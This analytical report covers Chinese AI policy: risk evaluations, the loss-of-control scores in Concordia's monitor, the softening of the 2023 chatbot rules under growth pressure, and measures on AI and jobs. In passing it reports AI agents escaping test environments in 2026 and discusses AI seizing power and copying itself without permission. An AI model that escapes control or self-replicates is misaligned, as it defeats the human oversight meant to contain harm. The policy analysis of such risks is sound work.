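Few Chinese companies publish the results of tests for catastrophic risks. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 developers had published the results of any risk evaluations. Z.ai now shares somewhat more about how it assesses risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), although reviewers thought companies' disclosures in general still fell short. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks,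 but did not release the results.

Outside testers fill some of the gap. In November 2025 the government think tank CAICT published tests of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people with no expertise could get a model to write a complete cyberattack. CAICT has invited companies to register for its 2026 assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so companies that expect bad results can presumably opt out.

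Concordia AI also runs a public monitor that scores Chinese and foreign models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the highest loss-of-control score rose by 50 percent in a year, compared with 38 percent for biological risks and 31 percent for cyberattacks. The GPT and Claude families from the United States scored consistently low. Scores for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models spiked early, then improved somewhat.

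The later findings are more worrying. The May 2026 update of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, the risk scores in Concordia's monitor were several times higher than before, and multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had just launched a new version of the monitor, so a change of method may explain part of that jump.

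Some companies have responded to the danger. By the end of October 2026, Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, ByteDance had created a safety department and Moonshot had curbed the hacking abilities of its Kimi models. The companies gave something up by taking these steps, but it isn't clear whether they acted on their own initiative or because regulators pressured them.

### Would anyone enforce stricter rules?

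Chinese regulators tend to enforce AI rules in campaigns, inspecting companies and punishing violations for a few months before turning to other matters. This works fairly well for forbidden content, because a post that slips through can be deleted later. But it is a poor way to guard against an AI escaping human control, which might happen between campaigns.

Much of the daily work also falls to local governments, whose leaders advance their careers by delivering growth and investment. That can weaken enforcement, as it did during Beijing's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017. Officials in Hebei and Shandong, two provinces full of heavy industry, wanted to protect their factories, and some under-reported emissions, disabled air monitors or put off enforcing the rules. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities.

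AI companies could easily get the same protection. Anhui province has strongly backed the speech-recognition company iFlytek, for example, and Guizhou has built much of its growth strategy around data centres. Cheating would also be harder to spot. Anyone in Hebei could see the smog, but outsiders might not notice if a company ran a weak test or left out a bad result.

The pollution case also gives some reason for optimism, because Beijing did secure compliance once it cared enough to send inspectors. But it had years to discover the cheating, and the damage from a smoggy winter was not permanent.

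### What a frightened regulator would do

Zhang and colleagues want China to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make frontier developers commit in advance to what they will do if a model fails. Together with the lessons of the pollution campaign, their proposals suggest what Beijing would do if it seriously feared losing control of AI:

- require developers to test for dangerous abilities during training as well as before release
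- set thresholds at which a company must restrict a model or stop work on it, even if only its own staff use it
- make companies report escapes and near misses quickly
- have data centres watch for AI systems running copies of themselves without permission
- send inspectors who answer to Beijing and not to the province.

Beijing has not made any of these a specific legal duty for frontier developers. It also has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, a step Anthropic has advocated.

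California requires more than China in some respects. Since January 2026, its law has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks, including loss of control, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is a million dollars, which is trivial for these companies, and unlike Chinese chatbot makers, they don't need government approval to release a model. Still, California's politicians don't have the Communist Party's special reasons to fear a catastrophe, so if those reasons were driving Chinese policy, China would probably have passed such a law first.

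Defenders of China's approach can reply that its rules usually start soft and harden over several rounds, as happened with companion chatbots. In September 2025 the AI Safety Governance Framework named addiction to human-like AI as a risk, and draft rules soon turned that concern into mandatory safety features (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In April 2026 five agencies issued final rules that softened several of the draft's requirements but also banned virtual partners for minors.

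Rules for AI agents are following a similar path, from warnings about OpenClaw to a policy in May and work on a mandatory standard in July. The CAC could also begin imposing much stricter rules without a new law, by adding questions about biological weapons or self-copying to the assessment that every public chatbot has to pass.

This reply is fairly convincing for products that people use, but much less so for training. In September 2024, a year before it named addiction to companion chatbots, the Framework described AI seizing power. More than two years later, there is still no binding rule on training a model that might do so. Regulators probably acted on companion chatbots and OpenClaw because both had already caused visible trouble. Chinese policy discussions of companion chatbots often cited Character.AI, an American company that parents sued over a teenager's suicide. If regulators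 need a case like that before they act, a serious but contained escape in China would probably bring strict rules within a year, but they would not have that chance if the first serious escape could not be contained.

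## How has the need for growth changed Chinese AI policy since 2017?

Chinese regulators were much tougher on technology companies in 2021 than in 2023. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change to how China's leaders saw their own position. When the leaders think China is behind in technology, they treat AI as a source of growth and regulate the companies that build it more lightly. When they feel strong, they tighten ideological control. Growth also matters because a government can more easily absorb the economic losses from strict rules when the economy is growing fast.

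If this is right, Beijing's willingness to guard against an AI catastrophe may depend on both how well China's economy is doing and how dangerous AI becomes.

### Four periods

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Lead agency | Main policy | Economy | How leaders saw Chinese AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion, 2017 to early 2020 | Science ministry | National AI plan | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Behind |
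| Crackdown, 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | Largely caught up |
| Catching up, late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and NDRC | Rules on generative AI | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Behind again |
| Crossroads, since early 2025 | Not yet clear | Labels on AI-generated content | Weak; venture capital for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Near the frontier |

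The 2017 plan was meant to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese start-ups received 48 percent of the world's equity investment in AI in 2017, up from 11 percent in 2016 and ahead of the American share of 38 percent. Provinces and cities competed for AI companies with subsidies and research parks. Leaders thought of AI as a set of separate tools, such as speech recognition and surveillance cameras. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had little involvement in AI.

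By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and many in the Party believed the country had largely caught up with the United States. Regulators fined the e-commerce company Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in New York. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules for the algorithms that choose what people see online, and then for deepfakes.

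This confidence ended abruptly in late 2022. In October, the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large models. OpenAI released ChatGPT the next month, five days after the CAC signed its deepfake rules. Meanwhile, economic growth for the year was the second lowest in at least forty years, large property developers were in distress, and many local governments could not pay salaries. In November and December, people openly protested against the COVID lockdowns.

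### How the chatbot rules got weaker

The CAC at first carried on as before. On 11 April 2023 it published draft rules on generative AI, translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The draft required everything a chatbot wrote to be "true and accurate", and developers had to guarantee that their training data was accurate and objective. No company could have met these requirements, because language models learn from enormous amounts of internet text, much of which is wrong, and they also make things up.

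Chinese scholars held roundtables and published detailed proposals for softening the draft. The search company Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month earlier, lobbied quietly for similar changes. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, also name Xiaomi, SenseTime, Megvii, YITU and CloudWalk among the companies that gave feedback, along with research institutes tied to the industry ministry. The consultation closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved the revised text internally on 23 May. Musk landed in Beijing a week later, which is one more reason to doubt that his warning shaped the rules.

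The final version, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), is dated 10 July. These were the main changes:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What a chatbot writes | Must be true and accurate | Developers must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate |
| Training data | Developers must ensure that it is accurate and objective | Developers must take "effective measures" to improve it |
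| Forbidden output | Developers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Developers must stop it, correct the model and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Building profiles of users | Banned | Ban dropped |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Warnings and suspension, with fines only under other laws |
| AI that a company does not offer to the public | Unclear | Exempt |

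The fines hardly mattered, since 100,000 yuan is about $14,000, but a regulator could have used the accuracy standard to shut down any chatbot in China. The same revision that made the rules easier on business also added the exemption in the last row, which lets laboratories use dangerous models in-house without the CAC's approval.

Beijing gave up much less on politics. Chatbots still had to uphold core socialist values, and the CAC soon began to enforce this through the requirement that companies register their algorithms. Registration had been a formality, but according to the Carnegie Endowment, officials began to withhold it until they were satisfied with a model. In October 2023 a standards body proposed that more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts should be acceptable.

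The CAC approved the revised, softer rules in May, so the youth unemployment rate of 21.3 percent recorded for June could not have prompted them. The slump had already been obvious for months, though, and could still have influenced the CAC.

The draft probably changed partly because it was unworkable and any sensible regulator would have revised it. But Chinese drafts do not always get softer. In 2021, when the economy grew by 8.4 percent, the CAC published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, and the antitrust agency then joined in and apparently added a ban on using algorithms to strengthen monopolies. In 2023 the CAC again brought in other agencies, this time including the economic planners, and the rules got weaker.

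### Why the planners got a say

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is responsible for controlling content, so it has little reason to care how its rules affect investment. This was tolerable when growth was fast, but by 2023, Singer and Sheehan write, the Party recognised that policies focused purely on control were economically unsustainable.

The NDRC is responsible for the whole economy, so it was the natural choice to argue for growth when ministries disagreed. It tried to get officials to routinely assess how new rules would affect the economy, especially business confidence, before issuing them. The CAC kept its authority over political content. Sun and Zeng note that the final chatbot rules left the promotion of AI to other bodies, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries.

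The State Council (2025) has since made the NDRC's role more formal by putting it in charge of coordinating the AI Plus plan. Anyone in Beijing who wants to limit the training of frontier models would therefore probably have to persuade the ministry responsible for growth.

### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council wants AI to be a "major growth pole" of the economy by 2030. Its best-known targets are a "penetration rate" of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, such as AI phones and robots. The State Council did not explain how to measure this rate. Journalists often mistakenly describe the targets as shares of the economy, as in The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

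Officials have since given very different figures for AI adoption. In July 2026 the NDRC put AI penetration in key industries above 80 percent, according to etnet's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026). Later that year an industry ministry official said that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). The two figures probably measure different things. The target is so vague that Beijing could announce success in 2027 even if AI had not changed the economy much.

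The AI Plus plan has 14 numbered parts, the last of which covers AI safety. It lists hallucinations, biased algorithms and opaque models as risks, and calls for monitoring and emergency response. It does not mention loss of control. The AI Safety Governance Framework does, but the framework is only guidance, whereas provincial officials have to carry out AI Plus.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one.

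China's planners described demand as "sluggish" and listed an ageing population, property, local government debt and weak small banks among the country's problems, according to the translation in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. They set no fixed growth rate for the five years, but they still want income per head to double between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7 percent a year.

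China's planners want AI to help the economy grow. They want it used in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and they want the core digital industries to grow from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP. They also want researchers to explore routes to general AI, but mention this only briefly. They promise to manage risks throughout the life of an AI system, with stronger registration and security assessment.

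The plan was cautious about very large computing clusters and proposed feasibility studies for them. At a meeting on 29 June, the State Council was already calling for them to be built faster, according to HK01. It also promised at the meeting that safety supervision would vary with the type and level of risk.

### Can AI make up for fewer workers and falling house prices?

Singer writes in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the spread of AI could help with the property crisis, the ageing population and shrinking consumer confidence. The case is strongest for ageing, because the economy can grow with fewer workers if AI lets each one produce more. In 2025 China's economy grew by 5 percent and output per worker by 6.1 percent, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1 percent. The planners expect productivity to keep growing faster than GDP.

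AI is a much less obvious remedy for the property slump. It cannot create demand for empty flats, so it could only help indirectly, by giving investors and local governments another source of income. China's core AI industry now has a market size of 1.2 trillion yuan, which would be less than 1 percent of the country's annual GDP of over 140 trillion even if all of it counted towards GDP. AI could add more by making other industries productive, but planners themselves complain that China already makes more than people want to buy. Using AI to produce even more would not solve that unless wages or public spending also rose.

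So Beijing is relying on AI for growth that it may not deliver. That could make the leaders less cautious, because a government with other good ways to grow could more easily delay a dangerous system. But if AI turns out to add little to growth, they could become more cautious, because limiting it would do little economic harm.

### Which has won since DeepSeek?

Singer and Sheehan's explanation was hard to test before 2025. China's leaders felt technologically strong during the crackdown, when the economy had rebounded, and weak in 2023, when it had slumped, so either factor could have driven policy. DeepSeek's success then raised technological confidence without a matching economic recovery. Caixin's *China's Economy Isn't Stalling, It's Pivoting* (2026) described AI companies lifting confidence while falling house prices held back spending. If technological confidence matters more than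 the economy, Beijing should have become stricter by now.

China's policy on domestic AI use has mostly put economic growth first. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang called for "a relaxed environment" for the AI industry, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). In February 2026, a year after DeepSeek's breakthrough, he was still calling for an open and tolerant environment, etnet reported. He was speaking at a State Council study session led by Zhou Bowen, who thinks safety should improve as fast as capability. Li also asked for better laws and ethical standards, but most of the official summary was about getting AI into commercial use.

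The rules on companion chatbots are better evidence than Li's speeches. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translated a critique of the strict draft by Chen He, a compliance manager at a securities firm, who predicted that AI companies would collectively raise concerns. As in 2023, officials then relaxed the draft but kept what they seem to have cared about most, in this case the protection of minors. China's AI companies were stronger than ever at the time, so if confidence alone made Beijing strict, one would expect the draft to have stayed strict.

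China has tightened control over AI mainly where this does little harm to the domestic economy. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly had to hand in their passports, and officials in Zhejiang province have screened the company's potential investors. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for large models and agents. A spokesman said these technologies could endanger humanity's common security if terrorists or other malicious groups obtained them. The controls would not stop Chinese factories from using AI. The State Council met on the same day and told officials to deepen AI Plus, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

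Asia Society's *Can China Reconcile Private-Sector Vitality with State-Led Innovation?* describes Xi as trying to combine Party control with the dynamism of private companies, rather than alternating between control and growth. This description fits 2026 better, since Beijing is promoting the use of AI while tightening its hold on the people and technology behind it.

### How good is the theory?

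The evidence covers only four periods, and two of them fit the pattern less well than they seem to. The crackdown began in 2020, when growth was just 2.3 percent. In the expansion period, the economy was healthy and regulation was light, possibly because China's leaders felt the country was behind, but possibly also because there was little AI to regulate.

It is also hard to know how confident China's leaders were at any given time. Singer and Sheehan think many in the Party believed around 2021 that China had caught up. But the researcher Meicen Sun, quoted in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), remembers Chinese science policymakers of that time as "still doing the catching up". Both could be right, since China led in facial recognition and lagged in other fields. Explaining the leaders' strict rules by their confidence is circular if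 that confidence was inferred from the rules.

Regulators issued some rules simply because the public was alarmed. In August 2019 a face-swapping app called Zao became the most downloaded free app in Apple's Chinese store within days, raising fears about privacy and deepfakes. Regulators issued rules two months later, in the middle of the supposedly lenient period. Companies also had influence during the crackdown. In 2020 the technology company Tencent published a report arguing that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC used Tencent's term in the title of its rules, but extended them to far more kinds of content.

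The theory is still useful as a rough guide. China's leaders tightened policy broadly only once, during a period when they felt confident about technology and, after 2020, had more growth than they needed. Since then they have lacked either that confidence or that growth.

### When precaution costs growth

The need for growth does not rule out strict regulation. In 2023, with the economy in its worst state for decades, Beijing gave up the demands it cared about less but still made companies hold back their chatbots until the CAC was satisfied with the chatbots' political content. Rules against catastrophic risk could also survive a weak economy if the leaders considered them as important as censorship. But they would need a sponsor, since no ministry currently has as strong an interest in preventing loss of control as the CAC has in controlling content.

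Some precautions would slow growth much more than others. AI Plus depends on millions of companies using models that are cheap and good enough. A limit on training the most powerful models would affect a handful of developers but would have little effect on most factories and hospitals for the next few years. Strict limits on AI agents would slow growth much more, because agents are part of what the 70 and 90 percent targets measure. If Beijing refuses to restrict frontier training, the fear of falling behind the United States is probably a bigger reason than the need for growth at home.

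The Five-Year Plan points to a cheaper approach for new industries, which it calls "trigger-based regulation". Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explains in the DigiChina collection that regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. She thinks China has treated generative AI similarly. This helps growth because companies don't pay to protect against dangers that never arise. But it would work badly for an irreversible loss of control over AI.

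If Beijing relaxes its rules when it feels behind, American chip controls that hold China back could also make it less careful. The events of 2022 and 2023 are consistent with this, but the slump alone might have led Beijing to relax its rules. Official concern about catastrophe has not followed the cycle. TC260 published its first description of AI seizing power in September 2024, when Beijing was still trying to catch up and was regulating companies lightly. The need for growth seems to have limited what officials require of AI developers much more than what they are willing to say about the danger.

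Singer argues that pursuing growth by spreading AI faster could also bring some of its dangers sooner. He reports that experts brought together by TC260 have discussed whether terrorists could misuse openly available models and whether AI could help novices build biological weapons. By the time such risks arrive, hospitals, power companies and local governments may depend on the systems that regulators would want to switch off.

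## Has fear of unemployment led Beijing to slow the use of AI?

Fear of unemployment has probably led Beijing to slow the use of AI, though only in a few industries and for months at a time. After an outcry over driverless taxis in Wuhan in 2024, regulators reportedly stopped approving new ones. Since then, arbitrators and judges have made it harder to fire people whose work AI can do, and in October 2026 the State Council issued national guidelines on AI and jobs. But the guidelines leave companies largely free to decide, and the government is still pressing them to adopt AI.

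### The robotaxis of Wuhan

In 2022 Baidu got permission to run driverless taxis in Wuhan. By July 2024 it had about 400 of them there, under the brand Apollo Go. A 10-kilometre ride cost 4 to 16 yuan, compared with 18 to 30 yuan in an ordinary ride-hailing car, according to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*. Human drivers averaged 13 orders a day, while a robotaxi could get 20.

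Drivers were struggling before robotaxis arrived. China had 7 million registered ride-hailing drivers, up from 4.4 million two years earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by Astro Awani, and for many of them driving was a last resort in a weak economy. In late June a Wuhan taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Sheehan points out that the letter was mostly about ride-hailing apps, but people online seized on the part about robotaxis. On 7 July an Apollo Go car hit a jaywalker, who was not seriously hurt, and drivers' jobs became one of the most discussed subjects on Chinese social media. Wuhan's transport bureau replied that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that the city had 400 robotaxis, not the 1,000 people were talking about.

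It is less clear whether the drivers did more than complain. One of Sheehan's contacts said they had held a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the service stopped working. Sheehan looked for a record of this and found none. The story may be only a rumour, or censors may have been unusually thorough. Scanlon writes that taxi drivers petitioned the city, and Bloomberg reports that residents "protested", but neither describes a demonstration.

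The freeze on approvals has better support than the strike. Bloomberg reported in *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Straits Times) that regulators stopped issuing approvals in late 2024 to calm the public and started again in early 2025. Scanlon adds that the freeze covered new Baidu vehicles and the company's expansion into other cities. Neither cites an official announcement. If there was a freeze, it came some time after the outcry, since Guangzhou was still promising in August to open roads across the whole city to self-driving trials.

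Beijing wants Chinese companies to beat Waymo, their American rival, so even a short freeze was a sacrifice, though not a large one. The securities firm Haitong International estimated that Apollo Go was losing almost $11,000 a year on each car in Wuhan, so the freeze delayed Baidu more than it hurt it financially.

Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, may be another case. In November 2025 an industry representative in Beijing told Scanlon that Meituan had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect the company's millions of couriers. Scanlon presents this as one person's account.

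### Why officials began to worry

Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously. Before that, most officials had apparently expected growth to absorb displaced workers, as it had during the reform era.

Sheehan also asked roughly 12 Chinese policy experts, who inform regulation and company policy, to rank seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. He did this in early 2024 and again in early 2026. The risk to jobs rose from sixth to second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five, which included catastrophic risk.

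Sheehan calls these polls "very unscientific". They included so few people that two or three changing their minds could move a risk several places in the ranking. The participants were not a random sample and may not have given their real opinions. They also answered before AI agents escaped from test environments that summer, so they might rank catastrophic risk higher today. The rise in concern about jobs is more believable than the exact ranking, because official documents changed in the same direction.

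Most of the evidence about what the top leaders think is hearsay. Sheehan heard that He Lifeng, a vice premier who ran the NDRC until 2023, was personally worried about AI and jobs and had commissioned a study. Singer reports a rumour that the NDRC was commissioning a large study of the subject. Both accounts could easily come from the same rumour.

The official figures explain why any new threat to jobs would alarm the government. They also give little sign that AI has made things worse so far. The table shows the unemployment rate among people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities, excluding students:

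| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| September | 17.7% | 18.0% |
| October | 17.3% | 17.2% |

The latest figure comes from UDN's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026), and the October 2025 figure from RTTNews' *China Urban Youth Unemployment Rate Falls* (2025). The rate jumps every summer when students graduate, and a record 12.7 million were due to graduate in 2026, according to UDN's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026). The August rate of 18.9 percent is the highest since the statistics bureau began leaving out students, according to Milliyet's *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı* (2026). The bureau made that change in December 2023, so these figures are not comparable with the 21.3 percent reported for summer 2023.

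Overall urban unemployment was 5.1 percent in October of both years. Among people aged 30 to 59, it was 3.9 percent in October 2026. The rates hardly moved over those 12 months, even though AI improved greatly. AI may still have destroyed jobs, since new jobs elsewhere could have hidden the losses and people who stop looking for work aren't counted as unemployed. But Beijing seems to be reacting more to what AI might do to employment than to any effect it has measured.

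### A paragraph here and there

In September 2024, two months after the collision in Wuhan, the Party and the State Council told officials to "proactively respond" to the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment (Zhou, 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*). The instruction was one point in a long document about jobs in general, which officials had probably started drafting before people became angry about robotaxis.

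The AI Plus plan of August 2025 went further, telling officials to strengthen assessments of the risk that AI applications pose to employment and to steer innovation towards uses that create jobs. Sheehan at first took these assessments for a vague promise, but a couple of months later a standards group finalised a national standard that included guidance on how to carry them out for generative AI. The guidance is general and nobody has to follow it yet, but that could change. The requirement to label AI-generated content began in a 2021 regulation that officials hardly enforced and became a detailed obligation four years later.

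The AI Safety Governance Framework became blunter about jobs in the same period. The 2024 edition referred to AI "transforming traditional views on employment". The September 2025 edition said that AI was reducing the value of labour and causing "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document on AI and jobs, according to the Hunan provincial government's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). In June the State Council released a five-year employment plan, *实施就业优先战略"十五五"规划* (2026). The plan opens by tying employment to the country's lasting stability, and makes avoiding mass unemployment the "bottom line". No official text comes closer to the argument that the Party needs people in work to stay in power.

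### Firing a worker because AI can do the job

The strictest limits so far come from ordinary labour law. Liu joined a Beijing technology company in July 2009 to collect map data by hand. In early 2024 the company switched to AI and abolished his department, and that December it dismissed him. According to L&E Global (2026), an alliance of employment law firms, the company relied on a clause that allows dismissal when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes a contract impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on a new one.

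Under Beijing's guidelines, such a change must be something the employer could neither foresee nor control, such as a natural disaster, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026). The arbitration panel decided that adopting AI was a business choice, so it did not justify firing Liu. The decision came from arbitration, not from a court as Scanlon says, and Beijing's labour bureau published it in December 2025 as a model for similar disputes. Scanlon adds that companies must first try to renegotiate the contract, retrain the worker or find another post.

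A court in Hangzhou reached the same conclusion about another technology worker in a case that became public in April 2026. The court designated its decision as a model for other courts. A lawyer quoted in EHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) interpreted the ruling to mean that companies that benefit from AI also take on social responsibilities. Another lawyer, quoted in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), said people were now far more willing to sue.

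Unlike almost everything else discussed here, these decisions bind the companies involved. But they make it more expensive to fire people without making it more expensive to use AI. Liu's company owed him compensation but kept its automated system. The decisions also don't help people who are never hired, and reduced hiring is the most likely way for AI to hurt the young people whose unemployment rate worries Beijing most. Companies may even hire fewer workers now if they know they can't easily dismiss them later.

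Sheehan doubts that the authorities see this as a permanent solution and guesses that they want to slow the transition to gain time. That may be hard if the economy worsens. OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) reports that profits are already thin and the Iran war has raised costs, so companies will be looking for savings.

### The October guidelines

The document that the labour ministry had promised came out on 23 October 2026, from the General Office of the State Council, which gives it more authority than a ministry's own notice. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) counts 18 tasks in six areas:

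- creating jobs through AI
- adopting AI in ways that are easier on employment
- teaching workers digital skills
- improving employment services
- strengthening labour rights and social security
- monitoring and responding to the risk of job losses.

Much of this is training, career advice and help for start-ups, which few people would oppose. Only the second and last areas include measures that could slow AI down.

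The best known is the "unemployment buffer period", in which a company introducing AI on a large scale would tell the affected workers in advance and help them retrain, move to another post or find a job elsewhere. In the Chinese wording, given in IT Home's *国务院办公厅：积极增强人工智能创造就业机会等正面效应* (2026), the state "encourages" companies to "explore" such a system, so a company that gives no notice has not broken any new rule. Some news reports have nevertheless described the buffer period as a requirement.

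The risk assessments might matter more. Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, explains that they apply to AI projects that could seriously affect employment in fields where companies need permission to enter the market. Robotaxis seem to be an obvious example. Officials in these fields can already refuse permission, and the assessment gives them a reason to do so. But Rai mentions no level of job losses at which they would have to refuse.

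The State Council wants officials to be "steady and prudent" about how widely, intensively and quickly companies in labour-intensive industries use AI, and to limit the harm to workers as far as possible. It wants AI used first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. It sets no quotas, so a mayor who wants an automated factory can probably justify it as prudent.

| Measure | Who has to act | How binding is it? |
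|---|---|---|
| Buffer period | Companies | Voluntary |
| Risk assessments | Officials who control market access | An instruction to officials, with no stated threshold for refusing a project |
| Caution in labour-intensive industries | Officials | A general instruction without targets |
| Adding AI to existing plans against mass unemployment | Officials | An instruction to prepare |
| Pay, rest and unemployment insurance | Employers and local governments | Mostly duties that already exist |

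Local governments are to carry out the guidelines "in accordance with local conditions", according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026), which gives them a lot of room to put growth first. The labour department and the NDRC, the planning department, coordinate the work together, so the NDRC is now helping to protect workers from AI while also being in charge of spreading its use.

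### Pay people, or keep them at work?

A government that expected AI to destroy many jobs could accept the losses and pay the people affected. Cai Fang, one of China's best-known labour economists, wants Beijing to consider this. In February 2026 he argued that AI would soon match or surpass human intelligence and increasingly replace all human jobs. According to Scanlon, he called for the government to spend more on social programmes and explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. He would also subsidise jobs that are valuable but hard to make more productive, such as those in the performing arts, and businesses with "nostalgic value", such as bookshops.

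In the meantime, Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* also recommends better welfare and reform of household registration, the system that ties many public services to a person's official home town and so leaves migrant workers with less protection. His 2025 paper, *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业*, argues that law and policy should steer AI developers away from aiming to replace workers. It also warns that new jobs may be fewer than the old ones and may arrive later.

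Xi has been hostile to generous welfare. In a 2021 speech he warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" and criticised Latin American countries for creating a class of lazy people with unearned incomes. Part of his objection was practical, as he also warned governments against promising more than they could afford. Sheehan thinks Xi has a deeper conviction as well, and notes that the "safety net" for workers described in People's Daily in March 2026 consisted of education and training, not money.

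The October guidelines are a small step in Cai's direction, though they do not offer a basic income. They promise better social security for people in flexible work and changes to how income is distributed, so that workers share in the gains from AI.

A state that supported the unemployed generously could let companies automate quickly and still hope to avoid unrest. If Xi won't support the unemployed financially, he has to keep most people employed, and slowing AI in the industries with the most workers is one of the few ways to do that.

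### Has AI spread more slowly?

Scanlon thinks it might have, but leaves the question open. Beijing fears strikes and protests, which gives it a reason to hold back when AI visibly takes people's jobs, so China's political system may be worse at handling disruptive change than many people assume. This usefully corrects the idea that an authoritarian government can automate whatever it likes. For example, ride-hailing drivers in Wuhan seem to have delayed a company with powerful backers, even though they have no vote.

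The evidence since Scanlon wrote in May 2026 is mixed. The October guidelines and Beijing's wish to go slowly in labour-intensive industries support the argument. But UDN dates the guidelines to 16 October, the same day the State Council told officials to deepen AI Plus, and the guidelines count AI Plus among the ways to create jobs. Caixin reported that by the end of October robotaxi companies were adding cars faster than before.

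Beijing has slowed particular uses of AI without slowing AI as a whole. An ageing workforce makes this easier, because in many places AI can fill jobs that nobody is available to do. It is also easier to slow the use of a technology in which China has a comfortable lead. Tang Yao, an economist at Peking University, told Reuters in 2024 that China did not need to push robotaxis at full speed because it was already at the forefront. China has no such lead in the most capable AI models.

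In Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), Wei Qijia, a researcher at a centre under the NDRC, proposes regulating "unnecessary" displacement, where a company replaces workers with no benefit to society. That would still allow most automation that saves money, depending on who decides what counts as a benefit.

### From lost jobs to lost control

The Wuhan case shows that China's leaders will accept some delay to a technology they want. They may not do the same to prevent an AI catastrophe, because job losses are much easier for them to notice. Drivers who lose customers complain, and the censors who watch the internet for signs of anger see those complaints. The unemployment rate also comes out every month. A model that is slowly becoming harder to control may produce no complaints or statistics, and the people it would harm don't know that they would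 be affected.

In 2024 the Framework described AI seizing power from humans but contained little that was alarming about jobs. Two years later, the State Council had issued guidelines on jobs but no equivalent existed for loss of control. The mandatory standard for AI agents could partly close that gap, and it would bind companies more firmly than the October guidelines do. Still, by this rough comparison, job losses, which people were angry about, moved up the agenda faster than loss of control, even though experts had described loss of control in more frightening terms.

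The same record also gives some reason for hope, because Beijing is planning for mass unemployment even though AI has not yet caused it in China. Cai told a conference in 2026 that policy should be in place before the effects are felt, and much of the guidelines' last section is an attempt to do that. Beijing could prepare for loss of control in the same way. For jobs, though, it had an early warning in Wuhan, and the worst case resembles the layoffs of the 1990s, which the leaders know well. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 may turn out to be a similar warning. The guidelines came 27 months after the outcry in Wuhan and were mostly voluntary. At that pace, a comparable document on loss of control would appear in late 2028.

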